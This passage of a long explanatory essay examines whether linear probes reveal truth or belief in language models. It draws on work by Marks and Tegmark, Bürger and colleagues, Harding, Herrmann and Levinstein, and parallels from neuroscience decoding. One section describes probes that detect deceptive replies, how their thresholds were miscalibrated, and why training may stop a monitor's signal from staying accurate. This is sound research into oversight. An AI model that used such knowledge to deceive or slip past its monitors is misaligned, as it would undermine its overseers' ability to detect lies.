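| Recall of facts | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." | 31,960 |
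| Likely or unlikely text | Ordinary text ending in a probable or improbable word | 10,000 |

They took some care to remove easy clues. For instance, they chose the countries in false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in true ones, so that a probe couldn't learn that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

To choose which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and swapped in activations, one at a time, from a run with "Toronto" instead. Swaps at the end of the statement, including the full stop, moved the model's output towards TRUE. They suspected that the model stored whether the whole statement was true there, and they trained their probes on those activations.

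### The difference-of-means probe

Their preferred probe needs no optimization. It takes the average activation $\mu^+$ over the true statements and the average $\mu^-$ over the false ones, and uses the difference as its direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation minus the overall average. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they use $\sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x)$ instead, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class.

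An invented example shows why one might want both versions. Suppose a model stores truth, $t = \pm 1$, and an unrelated property $s$ in two activations, $x = (t + s,\; s)$. Since $s$ averages out, the difference of means is $(2, 0)$. Adding this to a false statement's activation changes $t$ from $-1$ to $+1$ without changing $s$, which is what an experimenter wants from an intervention. But the best way to read $t$ is to compute $x_1 - x_2$, which corresponds to the direction $(1, -1)$. Adding $(1, -1)$ to the activation also raises $t$ by 2, but it lowers $s$ by 1. Logistic regression tends to find the direction that reads $t$ well, and the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction moves the difference of means towards it.

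Two linear probes can be equally accurate and still have different directions, so we can't identify either one as the truth direction from accuracy alone.

The difference of means is also closely related to usable information. *The Geometry of Truth* cites a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if the average activation is the same for every label. In the earlier toy case, where the label was the product of two activations, the average activation was zero for both labels, which also explains why a linear probe got 0 bits from it.

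### How far the probes transferred

In models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons, some using "larger" and others "smaller", were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. This held for logistic regression, the difference of means and Contrast-Consistent Search. It is hard to think of a superficial feature that sentences about the size of numbers share with sentences about Spanish vocabulary.

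The most obvious alternative is that the probes detect how likely the text is, not whether it is true. According to Marks and Tegmark, the log-probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. When the statements contain "not", the correlations become −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well on ordinary Spanish translations but worse than chance on data where likelihood and truth diverge.

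High accuracy on negated statements alone would not have ruled out likelihood, because a probe that can learn the sign from the data can use a correlation of −0.89 nearly as well as one of +0.95. Transfer helps rule it out because the probe has to keep the same sign on both kinds of statement. But transfer doesn't exclude a combination of features, such as a probe that reads likelihood and reverses its output when it detects "not".

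The general direction also seems to develop as models get larger. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from true and false "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one set would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated in a common direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

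### Changing the model's verdict

For the fourth step, they showed a model two Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE and a third to judge. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They scaled the direction so that adding it gave the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one.

Let $D^-$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ for false statements, $D^+$ the same average for true statements, and $D^-_*$ the average for false statements after the shift. The size of the effect is

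$$\frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

If the averages were −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and the shift raised the false ones to +0.56, the effect would be $1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85$. A score of 1 means that the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real truths. A matching formula covers the change from true to false. Some of the results were:

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
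|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

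A direction learned from statements about cities can almost completely reverse the model's true/false classifications of statements about Spanish words. In the smaller model, the direction found by difference of means has a much larger effect than the one found by logistic regression, as expected from the example with $t$ and $s$. This gap mostly disappears in the larger model.

The rows for likely text weaken the argument. This direction classifies truth badly, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it changed verdicts more than the number-comparison direction, whose probe was over 95% accurate on the same translations. Marks and Tegmark say they can't explain why it worked so well, but suggest that the 0.95 correlation between likelihood and truth on these statements may be the reason. If so, it is hard to tell from this test whether a direction makes a statement "true" or "likely". Only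 the last column shows a clear difference, with 0.27 for likelihood and about 1 for the truth probes. A better test would repeat the experiment on negated translations, where likely statements tend to be false.

### Why negation reverses a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on "not" with two directions instead of one. A general truth direction, $t_G$, separates true from false whatever the grammar. A polarity-dependent direction, $t_P$, separates them one way in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones. Write $\tau = +1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and $p = +1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated. Leaving out everything else about the statement, the centred activation is

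$$x = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

For affirmative statements this is $\tau(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them alone gets a direction proportional to $t_G + t_P$. Its score on a negated statement is then proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot \tau(t_G - t_P) = \tau\big(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\big)$$

If the general direction is longer than the polarity-dependent one, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it scores at chance on negated statements, and if the polarity-dependent direction is longer, it labels true ones as false and false ones as true. Its accuracy on affirmative statements can be perfect in all three cases.

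Training on both kinds of statement fixes this. With equal numbers of each, the $t_P$ terms cancel in the averages and the difference of means is $2t_G$. The activations still vary in two dimensions, but the probe now uses the one that doesn't depend on "not". Like the label in the toy case, $\tau p$ is a product, but a linear probe can recover it here because the network has already computed it and stored it along a separate direction.

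Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They built a classifier that estimates both directions and tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model may lie after some preliminary context. Its accuracy was 93.8% (± 1.5 points). In the summary of an earlier version of *Truth is Universal*, the figure was 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for Contrast-Consistent Search. That is impressive for a classifier trained on simple facts, but 52 scenarios is a small test set.

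The relative strength of the two directions depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction 0.09. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, both explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The transfer results fit the formula well. Probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well by the middle layers. So the two directions seem to be similarly strong only at one stage of the computation, before the general one becomes dominant. This supports the idea of a general truth direction, at least for simple facts, but it also means that a single-layer study's conclusions about transfer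 depend heavily on which layer it examines.

It is also possible that $t_G$ is made up of other features. When a reader asked about this, Bürger replied that the team couldn't rule it out because nobody can test every change in the data, but noted that the direction worked well on new topics and in the lying scenarios.

Later studies have found that probes transfer in some cases but not in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), for example, reports good transfer across five types of truth but almost none to two kinds of lying.

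### Why a text predictor might need truth

Language models are not trained to label statements as true, so it is not obvious why they would have a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) gives a possible explanation using a one-layer toy transformer. In its training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps the model predict the next statement. The model first memorized individual facts and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which lowered its prediction loss.

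This helps explain why a network would develop and use a truth direction. But a direction that develops for this reason might equally represent "the kind of text that gets things right" rather than truth. The two coincide in the toy data, but real models are also trained on novels and conspiracy theories, which can be internally consistent without being true.

### From truth to deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the approach to deception in 2025. They presented facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection to Llama 3.3 70B under two instructions, one encouraging honesty and the other deception, and trained a linear probe to tell the resulting activations apart. They scored each new reply by averaging the probe's score over its tokens. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless replies, they reported that the probe detected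 at least 96% of deceptive replies.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result only by copying the released code's apparent departure from the published method. The published method averages the token scores within each harmless reply, then takes the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless replies and took the 99th percentile of those. Correcting the calibration lowered the detection rate on the Roleplaying dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

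The fall means that the corrected threshold is higher, so the old one must have flagged more than 1% of harmless replies. Differences in length could cause this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 harmless replies have 100 tokens each and low scores, while the other 20 have 10 tokens each and high scores. The short replies are 2% of all replies but only 0.2% of all tokens, so they barely affect the pooled percentile, and the probe flags all of them. The correction doesn't affect AUROC.

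The partial reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* found a detection rate of 86.7%, but its 1% false-alarm rate was set on honest answers, whereas the 73.2% comes from a threshold set on ordinary chat. The reproduction therefore doesn't settle which figure is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that even a small change, such as using another layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

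The probe also ranks replies better for some kinds of lie than for others. When Cooney and colleagues trained the same type of probe on Qwen 3.5 27B, its AUROC was 0.91 on a varied set of lies that they instructed the model to tell, but 0.68 when they instructed the model to hide its knowledge of a user's gender. More varied training data didn't help overall. The median balanced accuracy over more than 30 models was 0.84 with the original data and 0.81 with a broader set. Marks and Tegmark had a more encouraging result with truth, since adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer.

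The evidence that such directions affect behaviour is also weaker for honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studied censored Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements detected falsehoods almost as well as asking the model to judge its own replies. The study also shifted the models' activations along a difference-of-means direction computed from the probes' training data, but other methods, such as first showing the model a few honest answers, more reliably made the models tell the truth.

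## The view that a representation must be used and can be wrong

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about linear classifiers, which they trained on brain scans years before anyone trained a truth probe. When a classifier can predict from activity in someone's visual cortex whether they are looking at a face or a house, many researchers conclude that this part of the cortex represents faces and houses. Critics reply that a state can contain information without representing anything. They think a state represents something only if the brain or model uses that information and the state could be wrong.

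### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

The argument for it runs roughly as follows. Successful decoding shows that the pattern contains the information. If the brain encodes something in a pattern, there must be a way to decode it. A state represents something when it carries information about that thing in a format the brain can use. A linear classifier works somewhat like a neuron, which weighs its inputs and adds them up, so the brain can probably decode whatever the classifier can.

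Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. A classifier may resemble a neuron and still rely on information that no neuron uses. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier will use any difference that helps it tell two conditions apart.

Their main evidence comes from V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. V1 encodes the orientation of lines in columns of cells, on a scale of about 2 mm in humans. A typical brain scan averages activity over blocks too coarse to pick out these columns, yet linear classifiers decode orientation from the scans well. Nobody is sure why. The classifiers may use slight unevenness in how each block samples the columns, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image. So even where scientists know what an area represents, they can't assume that a classifier reads the same thing.

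Decoding can also point to the wrong brain area. Most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. But Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT+. Failed decoding is also weak evidence that a representation is absent. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that some areas strongly represent which face the animal is seeing, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode this from brain scans.

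Part of this argument depends on the use of a brain scanner. A truth probe reads the same numbers that a language model's later layers read, and the components of those layers start by taking weighted sums of them. This makes it more plausible for a language model than for a brain scan that a linear probe reads information the system itself could read. But training can give the probe any weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, and nothing in that training favours the sums that the later layers compute.

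Ritchie and colleagues think that checking whether decoding predicts behaviour helps to repair the dictum but isn't enough, because a brain area can hold information that merely correlates with whatever the brain uses. Williams and colleagues ran such a check. They scanned people who were judging shapes, and could decode the shape's category from two visual areas. In one area, decoding worked when the person answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly. In the other, decoding worked equally well either way, which suggests that people were not relying on the information there.

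They propose testing a psychological model of how the brain uses the information. In signal detection theory, for example, people respond faster to cases further from the boundary between two categories. Carlson and Ritchie found that distance from a classifier's boundary predicted reaction times in this way. A comparable test for a truth probe would check whether the model is least confident in its own true-or-false answers about the statements closest to the probe's boundary, which the probe's high accuracy doesn't guarantee.

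### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues, who distinguish between carrying, formatting and using information, arrange these ideas into three levels. They don't rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. No state can misrepresent anything at this level. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who wears prism glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. The person's brain activity depends on the object's position as reliably as it did without the glasses, so it carries the same information. At Level 1 it therefore doesn't misrepresent the position, although it seems natural to say that the person's visual system does.

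The same problem arises with truth. Suppose an activation has one value for true statements and plausible false ones, and another value for implausible false ones. At Level 1, it represents "true or plausible" and is correct for every statement, so we can't say, as we might want to, that it represents truth but is wrong about the plausible falsehoods.

At Level 2, a state must carry information that is useful for the system's goals, or hold it in a usable format. Errors become possible because the state has a function. If a brain area's function is to detect people, responding to an electrical outlet as it would to a face is an error.

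Whether a format is usable depends on the decoder. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but a linear decoder can't extract it. Most neuroscientists would therefore say that the retina doesn't represent which object is there. Yet the rest of the brain is a more complicated decoder that does extract this information, so the brain can use the retina's format even though an outside observer with a linear decoder can't. Linear probes can underestimate what the brain can use, because single neurons also compute non-linear functions, or overestimate it, because each neuron connects to only a few others.

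At Level 3, the system must use the state. Someone who judges which way a field of dots is drifting has many neural states that carry information about the dots' directions, but only those that affect the judgment count. Researchers usually test this by changing the state and watching what happens.

Even a successful intervention may not reveal what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small moving objects and triggers the frog's attack. They still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". A direction that changes a model's verdicts could similarly represent "true", "widely accepted" or "the kind of thing to agree with".

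A truth probe's accuracy on new statements is Level 2 evidence, but the claim that a model said something because it believed it belongs at Level 3 or higher. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations and which level they used in their publications. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody said the reverse.

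### How to test for use and error

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these ideas into experiments on language models. In this account, a layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses this information for some task, and an activation could misrepresent the property.

To test for information, researchers train a probe and check that its loss on new examples is low. The other two tests require changing an activation $x$ into a new one, $a(x)$. Let $g(x)$ be the probabilities a truth probe assigns to "true" and "false", and let $H$ be their entropy.

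To test for use, the change should make the probe less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(x))\big) > H\big(g(x)\big)$$

Moving a probe's probability from 95% to 50%, for instance, raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. If the model used the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the loss. Harding gives the example of a model continuing "the man with the children". If removing information about singular and plural shifts the model from 99% "is" to an even split between "is" and "are", that is evidence that it used the information. A shift to 99% "was" would mean that something else had gone wrong.

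To test for misrepresentation, researchers take cases where the model made a mistake and move the activation towards the correct label. When a statement is definitely true or definitely false, this means raising the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. If the model's output then improves as expected, the original activation misrepresented the statement.

Both tests have two demanding conditions. First, the change must work for every successful probe that might plausibly read the activation the way later layers do, because nobody knows which probe does. Second, it must leave other properties alone, so that probes for those properties give nearly the same output before and after the change. To apply the tests in practice, Harding suggests training several probes and choosing a list of properties to protect.

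Changing a truth score while holding a related property fixed can require a larger change to the activation. If a truth direction and a likelihood direction both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8, a step of length 1 along the truth direction raises the truth score by 1, but it also changes the likelihood score. To keep the likelihood score fixed, we can step along the part of the truth direction that is perpendicular to likelihood, but the same increase in the truth score then takes a step of length $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 1.67$. With a cosine of 0.95, it takes a step of length 3.2. A large step may push the activation outside its usual range, and the model may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to truth.

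Marks and Tegmark's interventions made a model call false translations true. By this standard, that is good evidence that the model uses the representation, but the interventions did not hold likelihood fixed. Researchers who intervene also still face the problem of choosing a decoder. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that some causal tests become trivial if researchers can use arbitrarily complex decoders.

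Harding also defines misrepresentation relative to a task. An activation that marks a popular myth as true is an error if the task is to answer questions correctly, but it may be working as it should if the task is to predict what people write.

### Four standards for belief

Belief is more demanding than representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on language models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't collect the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter a model's internal states much more precisely than they can a person's. So they propose looking for an internal marker that labels sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. To count as belief-like, it should meet four standards:

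- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

Each standard is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards predicting text. Evolution selected only for reproduction, but humans still track the truth about many things because doing so is useful.

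Their standards address failures they had reported in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, which failed on statements containing "not", and Contrast-Consistent Search, whose accuracy didn't carry over reliably to negated statements either. A probe can be very accurate on a dataset with no negations and still classify both a statement and its negation as true, in which case its output isn't a set of beliefs.

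Contrast-Consistent Search rewards a probe during training for coherence between the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, but the trained probe was not coherent about ordinary negations. A probe can be accurate or coherent while tracking something other than truth, so Herrmann and Levinstein don't rely on any one standard.

The failures are evidence against those probes, but not against the idea that models have beliefs. Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on both affirmative and negated statements, and it does better on coherence and uniformity, although negation is only one of many logical relations.

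### Nonsense can change a truth probe's output

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested coherence between different statements. They gave a premise followed by a conclusion to four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and measured how the premise changed a probe's output for the conclusion. For example, the premise might be that December falls in New York's winter, and the conclusion that New York's days are shortest in December.

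Relevant premises usually moved the probe's output in the right direction. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe trained on conclusions alone gave the conclusions an average probability of 0.50. The average rose to 0.78 after a supporting premise and fell to 0.24 after a contradicting one.

But irrelevant text also had a large effect. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters, the probability shifted 1.04 times as much, on average, as with the real premise. An unrelated premise shifted it 0.90 times as much. These figures count shifts in either direction, so they can be large even if the shifts mostly cancel out across examples. Training a probe with premises present reduced the figures to 0.52 and 0.58 at one of the best layers, which is still large for text that should have no effect.

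In Llama-2-13B, they also moved the activations of a premise towards "false" and measured the conclusion with the same probe direction. The measured probability fell by at most about ten percentage points for conclusions that followed from the premise, and rose for those that contradicted it. The model therefore seems to use the direction when it connects one statement with another. This is evidence only of internal use, because the experiment measured the effect with a probe and not in the model's output.

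Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to these models. They acknowledge that the incoherence could come from the probes or from the models. Some of it probably comes from the models, because several kinds of probe had the same problem and other researchers had already found that irrelevant text distracts models.

### When a probe calls a false sentence true

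Suppose a truth probe gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a 90% probability of being true. The probe may be wrong, perhaps because it tracks how often words appear together. The model may have misrepresented this sentence, although it normally gets the capital right. Or the model may have a false belief about Australia.

If we apply Harding's tests and the four standards, these explanations lead to different predictions:

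| Test | The probe erred | The model misrepresented this sentence | The model has a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question in other words | The model answers correctly | The model usually answers correctly | The model keeps answering "Sydney" |
| Ask about something that depends on it, such as where Parliament meets | The answer fits Canberra | The answer usually fits Canberra | The answer fits Sydney |
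| Move the activation towards "false" while protecting other properties | The model was already treating the sentence as false, so there is nothing to correct | The model's verdict on this sentence improves | The verdict improves, but other wordings need the same correction |

The tests assume that the model is trying to answer correctly. If it might be lying, its answers are weak evidence of what it believes.

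A model can also represent the right answer and fail to use it. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, and it may be common. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that some layers encode the probability of the correct answer along one direction and the probability of the answer the model will choose along another. A probe for the correct answer and the activation it read would then both be right when the model's answer was wrong.

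Accuracy can also mislead as a measure of a belief detector when the model has false beliefs. Suppose a model has beliefs about 1,000 statements and is wrong about 50 of them. A perfect belief detector would have an accuracy of 95%, because it would reproduce the model's 50 mistakes. A probe with 99% accuracy makes 10 mistakes, so it must disagree with the model's beliefs about at least 40 statements, which makes it a worse belief detector despite its higher accuracy. Training a probe on truth labels encourages such disagreement, because it penalizes the probe for correctly reporting a false belief.

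Simple statements are convenient because, if the model is right about nearly all of them, their truth nearly always matches what the model believes. But for the same reason, results on these statements can't show whether a probe has found truth or belief.

### Perfect detection without control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model uses what a probe detects. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model, 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe told the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

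If the model were using this information to decide when to refuse, pushing activations towards "invented" should make it refuse more often. Pushing them along a difference-of-means direction made it refuse less often. The researchers compared that direction with a refusal direction built from the model's output weights for words that tend to begin refusals. The cosine between the two was −0.06, close to what one would expect from unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions.

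Another detection direction, based on the output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", worked better. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83°, and adding this detection direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, so control was weak but did not fail completely. Removing a detection component from the activation for the Norlandia question hardly changed the model's prediction of the next word, which by Harding's test is evidence that the model wasn't using that component.

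But it isn't evidence that the model made no use of the information. Both detection directions were almost perfectly accurate but nearly perpendicular, so removing one can leave the other intact. Llama 3.2 1B had similar angles between its directions, and it refused every question about invented things while answering the questions about real ones. Some information about which things were real must have reached its output by another route. Harding therefore asks for interventions that work on every plausible probe.

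Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between directions doesn't predict whether researchers can steer a behaviour. For another behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting, one direction both detected the behaviour and completely controlled it, but even then a direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular.

They also rotated the cautious-words direction 15° towards refusal and tested it on new questions. Compared with no intervention, refusals rose from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions, such as a made-up treaty, and from 40% to 73% for obvious ones. This test didn't include the unrotated direction, so it isn't clear whether the rotation helped. On an earlier set of 20 invented things, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

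These results concern only invented names, which may simply look unusual. The length of a name's initial vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83% of cases. The models were also small, and the steering did not work well on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. Still, other work has found a similar gap between detection and control. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reliably detected medical hallucinations in four open models with a simple probe, but could not control them. As a counterexample, *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports a linear direction that detects when a text contradicts its source and also changes how often a model hallucinates. Because detection only sometimes comes with control, researchers have to test for control separately each time.

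### Why unused information can still matter

People who equate knowledge with usable information can accept all these results and still cite Hewitt's point that people often adapt networks to new tasks. Baker and colleagues agree that a definition based on use leaves out something important. They describe someone who has memorized the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing its meaning. The memory barely affects what the person does when they hear the language, but it becomes useful as they learn the language.

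An intervention with no effect doesn't guarantee that information in a model will stay harmless, because the model might start using it after a little more training. A monitor that reads an activation also uses it. Baker and colleagues allow for such outside users and point out that what a state represents can change with the user. A baby's distress leads to crying, from which a parent learns that the baby needs help. Similarly, an activation could function as a warning sign for a monitor even if it played no such role in the model.

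Information that a model doesn't use still can't explain its answers, and even someone reading that information from outside may have practical reasons to care whether the model uses it. Further training can change unused information without making the model's answers worse, so training won't necessarily keep that information accurate for a monitor. Brain-computer interfaces face a related limit. In principle, they could read any decodable activity, but experiments on macaques suggest that the patterns that work well are mostly ones the animal's brain already produces, presumably because it already uses them.

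## Whether any class of decoder is the right one

All three views of what a probe shows depend on a choice of decoder. Hewitt attributes knowledge to a network relative to a family of probes, the argument for a truth direction starts from a linear probe, and Harding's tests require a probe to measure what an intervention did to an activation. Several proposals give a reason to prefer one class of decoder. If one of those reasons is good, the amount of information a layer carries about truth no longer depends on which decoder the researcher chose.

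### Linear probes and the next layer

The usual defence of linear probes is that they read a layer in the same way as the network does. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio argued in 2016 that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer. A language model's last step does work like this. It multiplies the final activation $h$ by a fixed list of weights $u_y$ for each possible next word $y$, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

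$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h \cdot u_{y'}}}$$

The log of the ratio between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" is $h \cdot (u_{\text{TRUE}} - u_{\text{FALSE}})$, so comparing these probabilities amounts to applying a linear probe to the model's last layer. But truth probes usually work best near the middle of a network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that the main theoretical results that derive linear concepts from this formula apply only to the last layer.

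For middle layers, the argument rests on individual neurons. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation, so *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes a layer of $d$ neurons as $d$ linear probes. But each neuron then applies a non-linear function, and the network adds up the results. In the earlier toy case, where the label was the product of two activations that were each $+1$ or $-1$, a linear probe extracted 0 bits. Two neurons that replace negative sums with zero, a function called ReLU, are enough to compute that label:

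$$a_1 a_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2) + \text{ReLU}(-a_1 - a_2) - 1$$

A network can therefore use information one step later that no linear probe could extract from the layer before.

Real models store some features linearly, but not others. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Their counterexamples to the strong version include GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which arrange the days of the week in a circle, and three other models that place numbers on a spiral when they add. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong version as almost certainly false for transformers, but includes truthfulness among the features that a single direction predicts well.

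A linear probe can succeed or fail on the same circle, depending on the label. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, a linear probe can detect Tuesday perfectly, because a straight line can separate it from the other six days. But no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the other three.

Lee and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. When the probes instead classified stones as the current player's or the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, much as the label in the toy case depends on two activations. Similarly, a linear probe for truth may fail because it was trained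 on the wrong label, rather than because it is too simple.

There is also evidence that the features models use are linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable non-linearly. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that a Qwen model compares numbers using linear representations, even though the numbers lie on an underlying curve. However, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how models encode the probability distributions they predict, and concluded that purely linear descriptions are often inadequate even where a probe can read the feature locally.

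The idea that a language model represents truth linearly is a reasonable first guess. Testing it requires comparing linear probes with more flexible ones, so it can't be the reason for ruling the flexible ones out.

### Removing the limit

Pimentel and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that activations carry as much Shannon information as the sentence itself, proposed choosing the most accurate probe available, however complex. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, this follows from how a probe's loss breaks down:

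$$\underbrace{H_q(Y \mid X)}_{\text{the probe's loss}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{uncertainty that remains}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\big)}_{\text{the probe's own error}}$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$, and it is never negative. A lower loss therefore always gives a better estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a layer that encodes the answer.

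Using a perfect decoder avoids having to choose among decoders, but it gets the same score from every layer and from the raw text, so it can't show the differences that probes were supposed to measure. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and say that we would learn about language from perfect probes but nothing about the representations.

Their experiments also show how far real probes are from this limit. They compared BERT, whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks to predict parts of speech and kept the best. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory BERT can't do worse than fastText, but it did better in only five of eleven languages. Its measured gain over fastText was 0.27 bits in Korean, but −0.11 in Tamil and −0.13 in Turkish. A negative gain must arise because the probe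 is hard to learn from a finite dataset. So a large probe trained on real data still belongs to a limited class, even if nobody has specified the limits.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a better definition of "ease of extraction". Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, then proposed one that replaces the perfect observer with an agent that starts from prior beliefs and learns from a given number of examples. For such an agent, extra information can be harmful. Suppose two fair coin flips are independent, but an agent that has seen no data expects them to match two-thirds of the time. After seeing one flip, its average loss on the other is

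$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.085 \text{ bits}$$

The agent would have lost only 1 bit by ignoring the first flip, so the flip gave it −0.085 bits. This explains how BERT can do worse than simpler vectors when data is scarce. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under suitable conditions, the agent's information approaches the usable information for its family of predictors as the amount of data grows. A researcher using this framework therefore also has to declare the prior and the amount of data.

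### Control tasks

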